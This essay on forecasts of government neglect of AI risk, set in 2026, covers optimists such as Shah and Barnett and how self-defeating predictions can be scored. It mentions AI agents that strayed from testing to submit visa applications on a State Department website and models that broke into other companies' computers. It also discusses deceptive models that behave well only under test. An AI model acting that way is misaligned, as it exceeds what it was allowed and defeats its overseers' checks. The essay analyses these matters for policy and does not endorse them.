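Five days later he created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton says that the group is considering mandatory incident reports. He gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had recently submitted twenty incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. That incident was far less serious than extinction, but it did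 affect the government directly. The group will also examine the dangers of excessive regulation, and its outside participants include Sacks, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

Voters may have done more than the task force to raise the subject's importance. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the poll question combined the two, and voters also passed more than forty local measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills. Safety did gain some organised support. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, and Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits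 of AI systems that help to build their successors.

On 3 December the accord's signatories met the task force and agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to hire external auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Missing a deadline will be embarrassing, but the accord sets no penalty for it.

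### Where the forecast of neglect stands

| Kind of neglect | End of 2023 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | False | False in Britain and the EU; the White House noticed the warnings mainly to dismiss them | False |
| No action | False, though no law yet bound a developer | False in the EU and California; close to true of the federal government | False, though the new federal safety measures are voluntary |
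| Inadequate action | True by the pessimists' standard | True by the pessimists' standard | True by the pessimists' standard |

The bottom row uses Yudkowsky's standard of March 2023, an enforced worldwide moratorium on large training runs. No government has come near it.

A less demanding test is whether any public authority could stop a model it thought dangerous. At the end of 2023, none had a law written for that purpose. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to order a general-purpose model off the European market. No American authority has an equivalent power, although American companies build most of the strongest models. An American company could also obey the Commission and keep using the model in the United States.

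Governments have done more since 2023, but the models have also become far more capable. Biden's commitments covered systems that mostly wrote text, while the systems covered by Trump's accord have broken into other companies' computers. If the need for action has grown faster than the response, the forecast that governments would do too little is better supported now than in 2023, even though the forecast that they would ignore AI risk was plainly wrong.

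Hobbhahn's prediction that legislators would pass nothing foundational before 2030 has failed in Europe but still holds for Congress. The Democrats take control in January and could pass the FRONTIER Act. But Trump could veto it, and they will have 56 of the 100 senators, well short of the two thirds needed to override him. In November he told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any strict regulation of AI (Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"* (2026)).

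## Did the optimists' forecasts depend on the alarm they discounted?

The optimists predicted that developers and governments would correct problems as they appeared, without anyone needing to run a special campaign. If AI turns out well, the optimists may look right partly because people campaigned anyway.

Whether this is a fair complaint depends on what each optimist predicted and on what condition.

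### What the optimists predicted

In August 2019, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, gave an interview about why AI might be safe by default. The summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* reports a guess that people still quote. Shah put the chance that advanced AI will not cause human extinction "by adversarially optimizing against humans" at about 90%, even with no further intervention from current longtermists, and called the guess "extremely rough". Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future, and they did much of the early work on AI safety.

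In the transcript, the interviewer asks how likely things are to go well by default, without "us doing safety research or something like that". Shah says 80 to 90%, then 90%, while complaining that this feels far too confident. He later explains that he was imagining a world where the AI safety field vanishes, but its past work and conscientious AI researchers whom effective altruism never influenced remain. Those researchers notice failures and correct them.

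A comment under *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* points out that people reported the figure in three different wordings. One was the chance that AI systems "will be safe", which is a much stronger claim than that they won't kill everyone.

Shah's main reason for optimism was that AI would improve gradually. Systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and developers would learn from those failures because extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else. If an AI system went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at 70% or more, though he trusted that number even less. His forecast was about engineers and did not depend on government action.

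In November 2023, Barnett forecast that governments would adopt broad safety rules as companies released more powerful systems, and would make the rules stricter as capabilities grew, whatever the people worried about AI risk did. He also gave a 60–90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. A deceptive model hides its real aims, for example by behaving well only during tests. Barnett suggested testing models in a simulation, asking a second model to check the first one's answers for lies, or altering a model's weights and then questioning it.

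He worried that legislators would regulate hastily and badly, as he thought Congress had done in 1998 when it banned people from breaking digital copy protection even for lawful purposes. He therefore advised people worried about AI to work on making the rules good rather than relax, because he thought there would be rules anyway. He preferred cautious expert advice to broad public campaigning.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a different kind of optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They gave no probabilities, but they expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rearrange their work before they benefit much from a new technology. Electricity had hardly affected productivity statistics nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his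 first central power station.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own checks, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators add to that caution. For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control.

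### The charge against them

A critic could argue against all of these optimists as follows:

1. Institutions correct a danger only if somebody notices it and presses for action.
2. In 2023, people alarmed about AI catastrophe did much of the noticing and pressing.
3. The optimists forecast a good outcome as if those people were unnecessary.
4. So their forecasts depended on the alarm that they discounted.

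The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because society might have coped without the alarm as well. Some invented numbers show what the critic still has to prove. Suppose society has an 80% chance of handling AI adequately if alarmed people campaign and a 30% chance if nobody does, and there is a 90% chance that somebody will campaign. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

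An optimist who puts the chance of a good outcome at 75% is exactly right, but one who says it would be 75% even if nobody campaigned is 45 percentage points too high, because the chance without a campaign is 30%. Nobody is likely to discover this error, since somebody probably will campaign. If the chance were 80% with or without a campaign, the campaign would make no difference, and the charge that the optimist's forecast depended on it would fail.

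An optimistic forecast can also defeat itself, as the forecast of a wheat glut did when farmers acted on it. Suppose the optimist's reassurance persuades most of the campaigners to stop, so that the chance of a campaign drops to 20%. The chance of a good outcome then falls to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40.

The optimists and their critics therefore disagree mainly about the 30%, the chance that society would cope if nobody sounded the alarm.

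### Who else would have noticed?

Officials notice many dangers without a movement to press them. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes, and many people think automated trading played a part. Regulators needed no campaign to notice the crash, and they responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor use this as an example of how to regulate AI when it enters a new and risky area.

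Shah gave the example of unfair algorithms. "Someone noticed" that AI systems were not very fair, he said, and now a great many researchers work on fairness. Some of the people who noticed were investigative journalists, such as those at ProPublica who in 2016 examined software that American courts used to predict reoffending. They didn't need the AI safety movement to tell them what to look for, but they were worried and said so publicly. The example therefore shows that warnings can come from outside that movement, but not that they are unnecessary. Shah also conceded that companies kept using unfair systems while researchers worked on the problem. He thought this was right because the benefits outweighed the harm, but it would not be right with a system that might kill everyone.

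Lawsuits can also draw attention to a danger, but usually only after it has injured somebody who can prove it. Most of the ordinary ways a danger gets noticed share this weakness. They work well for harms that start small, which is why both Shah and Barnett put weight on gradual progress. Barnett contrasted his view with Yudkowsky's 2011 picture of a small team in a basement building an AI that soon reprograms itself. Nobody else would have any reason to regulate it. So far AI has developed much more as Barnett described, in products that millions of people use and journalists write about.

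These ordinary sources would probably have produced some regulation of AI in 2023, but ChatGPT alone gave officials no obvious reason to test for loss of human control. The critic therefore has good evidence that alarmed people did much of the noticing of catastrophic risk, but much weaker evidence for extending that claim to AI in general.

That distinction affects Barnett's two predictions differently. "Substantial regulation" of some kind would very likely have come without anyone talking about extinction. This is less clear for rules about deceptive models, because researchers who feared losing control of AI developed the idea that a model might fake good behaviour, along with many of the tests on Barnett's list. He expected officials to take expert advice and arrive at roughly the rules that mainstream AI safety researchers would write, so his most specific forecast depends on these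 researchers continuing to work and officials continuing to listen to them. He would probably accept this, since he said that people still needed to work on AI risk and doubted only that they needed to fight for regulation to happen at all.

His evidence for that is weaker than it looks. He listed the pause letter and the extinction statement among the signs that society was paying attention, but people alarmed about AI had organised both. We can't infer from the events of 2023 what governments do when nobody writes such letters.

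Barnett has also argued that societies usually regulate new technologies too heavily, and said he could hardly name one that was clearly underregulated. One reader answered with synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, which Soares had used as his test case. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops are familiar examples of heavily regulated technologies, and both faced large protest movements. If the rules came partly from the protests, then Barnett's pattern, even if real, shows what happens to technologies that frighten organised groups, and an optimist can't use it to prove that such groups are unnecessary.

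### Counting the alarmed as part of society

An optimist can reply that the forecasts included the alarm from the start, because worried people belong to society as much as judges and journalists do. When a danger appears, some people get frightened and make a fuss, and officials respond. Schubert's objection to stories about sleepwalking into disaster follows this reasoning, since he thought people act once they are pressed. Barnett, too, expected regulation to get stricter alongside "popular, growing fears" about losing control of AI.

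This is a good defence of the forecast, and it fits the optimist who said "75%" and added nothing about campaigners. But it limits what the optimist can recommend. A city's low number of fire deaths reflects the work of its fire brigade, so it isn't a reason to close the fire stations. Similarly, an optimist whose confidence in society relies on people sounding the alarm can't use that confidence to show that those people should stop.

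Barnett could answer that he was talking about additional alarm. There may already be enough that another open letter would add nothing or would rush legislators into passing a bad law. That position is consistent, but he would then need to say how much alarm is enough and how anyone would notice if it fell too low. Advice that is sensible for one campaigner may also be bad if all of them follow it.

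Shah can't count the alarmed as part of society, because he removed the AI safety field from his scenario. He also has less need to, because he said which people he was leaving out and which he was keeping, so his 90% doesn't rely on anyone he failed to mention. The figure may be much too high, but we can't check it against events, because the field grew instead of vanishing. Imperial's forecast of 510,000 deaths, which assumed the public wouldn't react, couldn't be checked either once people did.

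Even his scenario depends partly on earlier warnings, though. He assumed that developers would be careful, and some of them had learned to worry from the people his scenario leaves out. Altman was recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015. Shah allowed for this by keeping the field's past work in the scenario, so his forecast describes a society that had already heard the warnings.

### Who cleaned the air?

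Environmentalists and their critics had a very similar argument in the early 2000s. Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish statistician, claimed in *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001) that the environment was mostly improving and that campaigners had greatly exaggerated its problems. He wrote that the air in Western countries was cleaner than it had been for a long time, and he expected it to improve in poorer countries too.

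Neumayer (2001), in *Picking holes in litany of loss*, agreed with many of Lomborg's claims but thought he should have given the campaigners some credit. Neumayer wrote that their alarms, though "frequent and sometimes unfounded", had led policymakers to bring about many of the improvements Lomborg was celebrating.

FitzRoy and Smith (2002), in *Welfare, Growth and Environment*, were much more hostile. They objected that Lomborg credited economic growth with the clean-up. He relied on a theory that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises, then falls once people are rich enough to pay for a cleaner environment. He had criticised the cancer predictions of Rachel Carson, whose 1962 book *Silent Spring* attacked the overuse of pesticides, but he did not mention that pioneers like her had helped bring about the laws behind the clean-up.

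To show that the progress Lomborg described depended on the campaigners, his critics must show that laws cleaned the air and that alarm produced the laws. Economists have tested the first claim quite well. Fukushima (2021), in *The UK Clean Air Act, Black Smoke, and Infant Mortality*, studied smoke bans that spread gradually across Britain under a 1956 act. People burned more coal in winter, so she compared winter with summer as the bans spread. The seasonal differences in air quality and infant deaths disappeared. She estimates that cleaner air can account for 70% of the fall in infant mortality between 1957 and 1973.

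The American results are more mixed. Researchers writing for VoxEU studied places that faced tougher rules because they had failed federal air standards. The rules reduced fine particles, but by less than half as much as a simple before-and-after comparison suggests, because the air was also getting cleaner for other reasons. Indur Goklany went further in a book described in the Cato Institute's *Economics, Technology Cleaned the Air* (2000), arguing that growth and technology deserve most of the credit and that the air would probably have kept improving without the federal Clean Air Act of 1970. But part of his case is that states and cities were already cleaning up the air, which was also a government response to a problem.

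Lomborg's critics were right that progress had included a good deal of regulation, but they did much less to show that alarm had produced it. Britain passed its smoke law four years after a smog killed thousands of people in London, and six years before *Silent Spring* appeared. The Cato Institute says that people saw sulphur dioxide as a pollutant in need of control only after deadly episodes such as the London smog and one in Donora, Pennsylvania, in 1948. Even Hot Topic's *More lunacy from Lomborg*, a blog post that credits strict regulation for London's clean air, treats the smog as the event that changed people's minds.

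Optimists about AI can take some comfort from London, where a disaster prompted government action, as they expect AI incidents to do. But thousands of people died first, and the law took four more years. London could survive that delay, but waiting for an AI disaster is reasonable only if the early ones are survivable. The case for waiting therefore still depends on Shah's assumption that AI will fail in small ways first.

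### Waiting for presents or building a treehouse

In *Conditional Optimism*, the economist Paul Romer distinguishes two kinds of optimist. A complacent optimist, he writes, feels like a child waiting for presents. A conditional optimist feels like a child who wants to build a treehouse and thinks it will be great if she can find some wood and nails and persuade other children to help.

Romer was writing about natural resources. Over two centuries, the amount extracted each year grew at least a hundredfold, but prices showed no long-run tendency to rise, because people kept inventing better ways to extract them. These inventions cost so little compared with their benefits that progress seemed free, but Romer pointed out that somebody had to do the inventing. An optimist can make the same mistake about institutions. If regulators and engineers have fixed most past problems, the optimist can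 forget that somebody had to make them do it.

Romer, however, thought pessimism was more likely to foster "denial, procrastination, apathy" and anger than to get people to act. He offered no studies for this, and the research on frightening messages is divided. His advice to give people something they can build fits the tetanus experiment better.

By Romer's standard, Narayanan and Kapoor are conditional optimists, and they have become more openly so. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan summed up society's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track". Both were gloomier in May 2026, when they wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that they did not expect the transition to AI to be "smooth by default". They said that schools, hospitals and power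 grids had poor defences against cyber attacks, and that strengthening those defences would take money and planning. They called the government's efforts so far "underwhelming".

Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume that adaptation happens by itself. They attribute AI's slow spread partly to regulation, citing the American supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act. These rules owe something to earlier alarm, but that alarm was mostly not about superintelligence. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration its main powers over medical devices in 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield had injured many women. The European Commission drafted its rules on high-risk AI with uses such as hiring in mind. If the forecast relies on campaigners, most of those campaigners are not the ones whose fears about superintelligence Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

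They disagree with the alarmed largely about remedies. They are wary of measures that restrict people before anyone has shown harm, put the burden on companies instead of on the criminals who misuse their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. They recall an example of the damage frightened officials can do. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

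But resilience needs political pressure too. A legislator has to want to spend money protecting a hospital's computers before anyone attacks them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the federal government is bad at this sort of work, but they do not explain who will make it do better. Preparing banks for an attack is the kind of resilience they recommend, and the treasury secretary called the banks in only because Anthropic warned about Mythos.

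The charge fits Barnett better than it fits the others. He was a conditional optimist about whether AI rules would be good but closer to a complacent one about whether there would be any, and he used that second forecast to argue against broad campaigning. He reasonably believed that some regulation was coming anyway, but he had much less reason to think that officials would keep caring about deception and loss of control if the people who had raised those subjects became quieter.

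### When Washington stopped worrying

Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 provided a rough test. If governments adapt as a matter of course, the federal government should have kept adapting even after its leaders began to dismiss the warnings, but for more than a year it mostly didn't. In a May 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both they and their opponents support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Their testimony is stronger evidence than a campaigner's would be, because they had no wish to make the alarmists look necessary.

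The test is still a poor one, because the campaigners were still active and some were helping to get laws through state legislatures. The period therefore shows how one government behaved when its leaders discounted the alarm, not how a society would behave if nobody raised it. It also goes against Barnett's expectation that rules would tighten as models improved, though only in one country and over a short time. His forecast about deception runs until 2035. The federal tests that Trump ordered in June 2026 are about hacking, and companies can refuse them.

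The incidents of 2026 fit the optimists' forecasts better. The Hugging Face breach seems to have hurried two bills into Congress, so people do respond to small disasters, as Shah and Schubert expected. But much of the bills' content dated from the alarm of 2023.

An incident also can't warn people who don't hear about it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two others that became public only later, one in May involving RubyGems, a library of shared computer code, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute warns that similar incidents could go unreported in Europe if regulators read the reporting duty narrowly, and that American state laws may be badly suited to such incidents. Campaigners had pressed for the European rules and for the forerunner of California's law. Optimists who expect incidents to provide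 the warning instead of campaigners are therefore relying partly on rules that campaigners asked for.

Shah said in 2019 that evidence about how AI researchers deal with problems could change his mind. He expected them to fix the causes of a failure instead of patching the symptoms and releasing the system again. Outsiders can't easily tell which the companies have done since the summer. By October, Anthropic's agents had also strayed from a test onto the State Department's website. Similar failures at two companies within a year suggest that developers learn from each other's accidents more slowly than Shah hoped, but he was right that the small failures would come first.

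## How should a prediction be scored when it may have changed the outcome?

People who compare forecasters often use the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, so lower is better. This works well for rain because the forecast doesn't affect the weather. With governments, a forecaster may give one probability if people campaign and a very different one if they don't, so we first have to decide which to score.

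Suppose that in 2021 a pessimist puts the chance of neglect, meaning no action, at 0.9 if nobody campaigns and 0.4 if somebody does. An optimist puts it at 0.3 without a campaign and 0.2 with one. People then campaign, and governments act. We could score each forecaster's headline number, score only the forecasts that assumed a campaign (0.4 and 0.2), or give the pessimist credit because her warning may have averted the neglect.

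### Scoring the headline

Few people remember a forecast's conditions, so the pessimist's critics will quote only her 0.9 probability of neglect. Governments did act, so scored against what happened, her forecast has a squared error of 0.9² = 0.81, while the optimist's 0.3 has a squared error of 0.09. The outcome also favours the optimist by 7 to 1, because he gave government action a 70% chance and she gave it 10%. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now be 87.5% confident in the optimist.

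This comparison is a mistake, since both figures were for a world without a campaign. A headline forecast has to allow for the chance of a campaign. If the pessimist had put that chance at 50%, her headline would have been 0.65, halfway between her figures with and without a campaign, and her score would have been 0.42. Scoring this kind of headline makes sense because a forecaster does well only if she foresees everything that matters, including how people will react, and because anyone planning around what governments will do needs that number.

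But headline scoring gives a forecaster a worse score when her warning works. In the earlier formula for attentive governments, publishing a forecast of 0.9 cuts the real chance of neglect from 0.9 to 0.36. The forecaster can expect a Brier score of 0.09 if she seals her estimate and about 0.52 if she publishes it. If she cared only about her record, she would seal it, although publishing would do far more good.

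Intelligence agencies regularly face this problem. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, point out that if an agency had held usable information about the attacks of September 2001, the attacks would not have happened. A successful warning would therefore have made its own prediction false. They also describe how critics attack agencies for missing a threat, then for raising false alarms. The agencies respond by warning more or less readily, without getting any better at telling real threats from false ones. A pessimist widely mocked for a 2023 prediction could easily respond in the same way, by keeping quiet next time.

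### Scoring the forecast whose condition came true

People did campaign, so the forecasts to score are the ones conditional on a campaign, 0.4 and 0.2. The pessimist scores 0.16 and the optimist 0.04. She gave the actual outcome a 60% chance and he gave it 80%, so the outcome favours him by only 4 to 3. Scoring the conditional forecasts makes her loss much smaller, but she still loses because he was more confident that governments would respond to a campaign.

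The same figures show what each possible history would have told us:

| What happens | Pessimist's score | Optimist's score | Whom the outcome favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, no neglect | 0.16 | 0.04 | Optimist, 4 to 3 |
| Campaign, neglect | 0.36 | 0.64 | Pessimist, 2 to 1 |
| No campaign, no neglect | 0.81 | 0.09 | Optimist, 7 to 1 |
| No campaign, neglect | 0.01 | 0.49 | Pessimist, 3 to 1 |

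The pessimist should be scored on the first row, because that is what happened. Critics who quote her 0.9 are using the third row, and she may want to use the fourth, where she would score well, but neither of those happened. The 0.9 was her boldest claim, but it was about a world without a campaign, so it hasn't been tested. She would have scored 0.16 whether she had put that figure at 0.5, 0.9 or 1.

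A blog post, *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, argues that forecasters should routinely state what their predictions assume. They could then warn that disaster is likely if nobody responds, and also give an honest estimate of what will happen once people do. The post suggests that people disagree so widely about AI risk partly because they silently assume different amounts of safety spending and regulation. It also suggests that forecasters resist stating their conditions because a forecast that allowed for society's response would calm the fears that produce the response. Perhaps for the same reason, according to the post, climate scientists tend to sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers. A warning that begins "if nobody acts" may indeed frighten people less, since they can see that somebody will act.

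Conditions are also easy to abuse. A forecaster can add one after the event, or make it so vague that no real campaign ever satisfies it ("unless people press governments seriously"). She can also give her most extreme probability for a case she doesn't expect. For example, if she is sure that somebody will campaign, she can say that neglect is 100% certain without a campaign, with no risk to her score.

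It helps a little to ask forecasters how likely a campaign is as well. Suppose the pessimist had given a campaign a 90% chance and the optimist had given it 50%. There was a campaign and governments then acted. Multiplying each forecaster's probability of a campaign by their probability of action given a campaign, she gave that outcome 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and he gave it 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The outcome slightly favours her because she thought a campaign was more likely, but it still provides no evidence about what governments would have done without one.

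Accurate forecasts of how likely neglect is with and without a campaign may not show that campaigns work. In 2021 someone could have reasoned that people would campaign only if AI did something astonishing, and that governments would respond to the same astonishing thing. Neglect would then be much less likely in years with a campaign, even if the campaigners achieved nothing. The blogger Dynomight makes this objection to betting markets in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. The problem is serious for 2023, because ChatGPT probably encouraged both the campaigners and the governments. A pessimist who wants credit for understanding campaigns has to forecast what would happen if somebody started or stopped one while everything else stayed the same.

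### Giving credit for an averted outcome

The third approach treats the failed forecast as a success because the warning prevented what it described. This gives the forecaster credit for being useful, which is partly fair, since a doctor who frightens a patient into giving up smoking has done more good than one who correctly predicts his death and tells nobody. But the first doctor's forecast might still have been wrong about how ill the patient would have become if he had kept smoking.

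This approach can't measure accuracy, because it counts the pessimist as right if neglect occurs and credits her with averting it if it doesn't. She can't lose, so her best strategy is to publish a 100% chance of neglect whatever she believes. An expert and a fool would then publish the same number, and readers would learn nothing from it.

Her own figures limit how much she can claim. If people campaigned in 100 worlds, governments would act in 60 of them by her estimate. She gave action a 10% chance without a campaign, so if a campaign never causes neglect that would not have happened otherwise, governments would have acted in 10 of those 60 worlds anyway. The campaign therefore made the difference in 50 of the 60, or five in six. By the optimist's estimate, governments would act in 80 worlds and would have acted anyway in 70, so the campaign made the difference in only one in eight. Someone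 who began undecided between the two forecasters, and updated 4 to 3 in the optimist's favor after governments acted, would put the chance that the campaign averted neglect at about 43%.

The campaign as a whole deserves considerable credit, but the pessimist's forecast deserves a share of it only if it prompted people to campaign or helped them succeed.

Optimists can make a similar excuse. An optimist who predicted that governments would cope is right if they act, and if they don't, he can say he had assumed someone would sound the alarm. His forecast can't be shown wrong unless he said beforehand how much alarm it required.

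A long record makes both excuses harder for a forecaster to use. People will ignore some of her warnings, and if she knows what she is talking about, many of those disasters should happen. This is why it mattered what happened in countries that did little about the Y2K bug. If she claims that every warning people heeded averted a disaster, but no disaster ever follows the warnings they ignore, she is probably taking credit for preventing things that were never going to happen. A single failed warning is much less informative. Tetlock and Mellers note that two analysts can be equally good at recognising danger and still raise very different numbers of false alarms, because one is more concerned about missing a real threat. AI policy has so far produced little more than one case.

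### Can a score make forecasters honest?

Theorists have also tried to design scores that give forecasters a reason to be honest. They call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. The Brier score is proper as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected Brier score into two parts. If f is the forecast and p the real probability, it equals

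(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the forecaster's error. The second is how unpredictable the event is, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. A weather forecaster can reduce only the first part, but someone who can influence the event can also reduce the second by making the outcome more predictable.

Suppose officials copy each other, so that a forecast of neglect makes neglect more likely, and publishing a forecast of f makes the real probability 0.1 + 0.8f. The honest forecast is 0.5, because publishing it leaves the real probability at 0.5. Its expected Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. If the forecaster publishes 1 instead, the probability of neglect rises to 0.9 and her expected score improves to 0.10, with 0.01 from her error and 0.09 from the remaining uncertainty. She gets a better score by overstating the danger and making neglect more likely. Publishing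 0 would give her the same score and lower the probability of neglect to 0.1, but the Brier score gives her no reason to prefer it.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once she has published it, which makes it a fixed point as defined earlier. They consider scoring rules under which honesty is the single best policy when forecasts don't affect outcomes. For every such rule, they prove that there are cases where forecasts do affect outcomes, only one honest forecast exists, and a dishonest one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. A small misstatement adds very little to the error, because the penalty grows with the square of the misstatement, but it can improve the score by more if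 it makes the event easier to predict.

The gap between the honest forecast and the best-scoring one varies. With attentive governments and the earlier formula, the honest forecast is 0.5625 and the best-scoring one is about 0.545, a difference hardly anyone would notice. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen reactions. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast differed from the resulting probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers.

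For a yes-or-no question, such as whether there will be a summit, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as desired, provided whoever sets the score knows a limit on how strongly the forecast can sway the outcome. But every rule that works well makes the stakes absurdly uneven. An expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near a half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error as small as desired. The question that most divides pessimists and optimists is of this kind, because governments can fail to notice AI risk, notice it and do nothing, act inadequately or act well.

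Other approaches change more than the scoring formula. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen, settles close to an honest forecast if no single trader, such as a famous pessimist, has much influence on the market.

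### Betting on each option

Conditional forecasts avoid one of these difficulties. Boeken and colleagues imagine that officials order social distancing only if the forecast chance of many COVID-19 cases is above one half, and that distancing always works. Any unconditional forecast then defeats itself, because predicting many cases triggers the distancing that prevents them, and predicting few leaves the virus to spread. But a forecaster can say "many cases without distancing, few with it" and be right whatever the officials do, because her forecast affects the number of cases only through their decision about distancing. A forecast of whether governments will neglect AI risk, conditional on a public campaign, would meet this requirement only if it influenced governments solely by provoking the campaign, and not also by alarming a minister who read it.

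A forecaster may still have a reason to lie about an option that isn't chosen. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on the result of each option, the decision maker picks the option that looks best, and bets on the others are void. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager hiring one of two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If he reports this honestly, the manager still hires B, so the bets on A are void and he earns nothing for his correction. He therefore pretends that B is incompetent and drives B's figure below 70%. The manager then hires A, the worse developer, and the expert collects his winnings.

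Chen and colleagues solve this by making the decision partly random. The manager might hire the more promising candidate nine times in ten and the other one time in ten, then divide each score by the chance of the choice that produced it, so that scores on the less likely candidate, if hired, are multiplied by ten. The expert's expected score then no longer depends on how likely the manager is to hire each candidate, so he gains nothing by manipulating the choice. The researchers also proved that in this kind of market, no scoring rule can make honesty the single best policy unless every option has some chance of being chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that the experts don't need to know the exact chances, as long as they trust that every option could be chosen.

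Random decisions also address Dynomight's objection. Hanson notes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions avoid the problem of mistaking correlation for cause. If someone had decided whether to campaign about AI by drawing lots, ChatGPT could not have influenced the decision.

But as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out, the decision maker must then sometimes choose an option with a worse forecast. She can do this rarely, but then the scores on the rarely chosen option must be multiplied by an enormous factor, which also multiplies the most she might have to pay out. People who think AI could kill everyone are unlikely to accept even a one-in-ten chance of staying silent so that a forecast can get a proper score.

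*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids this problem by scoring two or more forecasters against each other, so that one's gain is the others' loss. None of them then benefits from steering the decision, and the decision maker can simply take the best option. The paper proves that only this kind of competition has that effect, and supports its approach with an experiment in a toy environment. Boeken and colleagues suggest two other methods. One rewards the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, which encourages good advice but not necessarily exact probabilities. The other estimates the forecaster's error from repeated cases, and needs at least two cases for each option.

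### Too late for 2023

All of these schemes work by giving forecasters the right incentives before they make a prediction. Yudkowsky's pay didn't depend on a Brier score in 2017, and applying a better rule to his essay now can't change why he wrote it. Neither he nor Soares gave a probability of neglect that could be scored.

The schemes also need information we don't have from 2023. Oesterheld and colleagues' rule requires a limit on how far a forecast can sway the outcome, and nobody has measured one for warnings about AI. Chen and colleagues' multiplier can give extra weight to a rare result, but nobody observed a result without a campaign, so there is nothing to multiply. Nobody can estimate errors from repeated cases either, because 2023 is a single case. Competition between forecasters might have made them more honest about a world without warnings, but we still wouldn't know which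 of them was right.

On a smaller scale, a donor with twenty congressional fellows and forty willing offices could place the fellows at random, then compare what offices with and without a fellow did about AI. That would be good evidence of what a fellow changes, but it would not show what the world's governments would have done if no one had ever warned them.

### Tests for the excuse

We therefore have to use judgement for old forecasts. When somebody claims that a failed prediction of neglect was really a warning that worked, four questions are useful.

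1. **Did the forecaster state the condition beforehand?** It isn't enough for her to remember having had it in mind. Tetlock and Mellers cite research showing that people who know how something turned out exaggerate how far they saw it coming, and find it hard to recall the probabilities they gave before. A reader of the blog post on self-defeating predictions suggested treating many unconditional forecasts as forecasts of the "default trajectory". That is often a sensible reading, but anyone can apply it to any forecast once it has failed.
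2. **Did the forecaster expect advocacy to fail?** If so, successful advocacy is evidence against her forecast and can't excuse it.
3. **Did the audience respond to this forecast?** A response to ChatGPT, or to a warning that AI is dangerous, doesn't count.
4. **Did the response really avert the outcome?** The thing she predicted must have failed to happen, by her own standard, and must have been likely to happen otherwise.

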